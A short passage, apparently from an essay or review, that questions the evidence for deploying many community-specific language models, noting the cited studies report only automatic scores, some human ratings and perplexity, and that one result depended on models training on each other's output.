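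The benefits are less certain than these drawbacks. Feng and colleagues report automatic scores and some human ratings of replies, and Hodel and West report perplexity. No experiment shows that a patchwork of systems reduces conflict or that varied architectures lead to new values. Hodel and West's result also depended on the models training on one another's output. Sixteen models that each learned only from their own community's chatbot would amount to sixteen separate single-model groups, each with less data and no text from the others to correct it.
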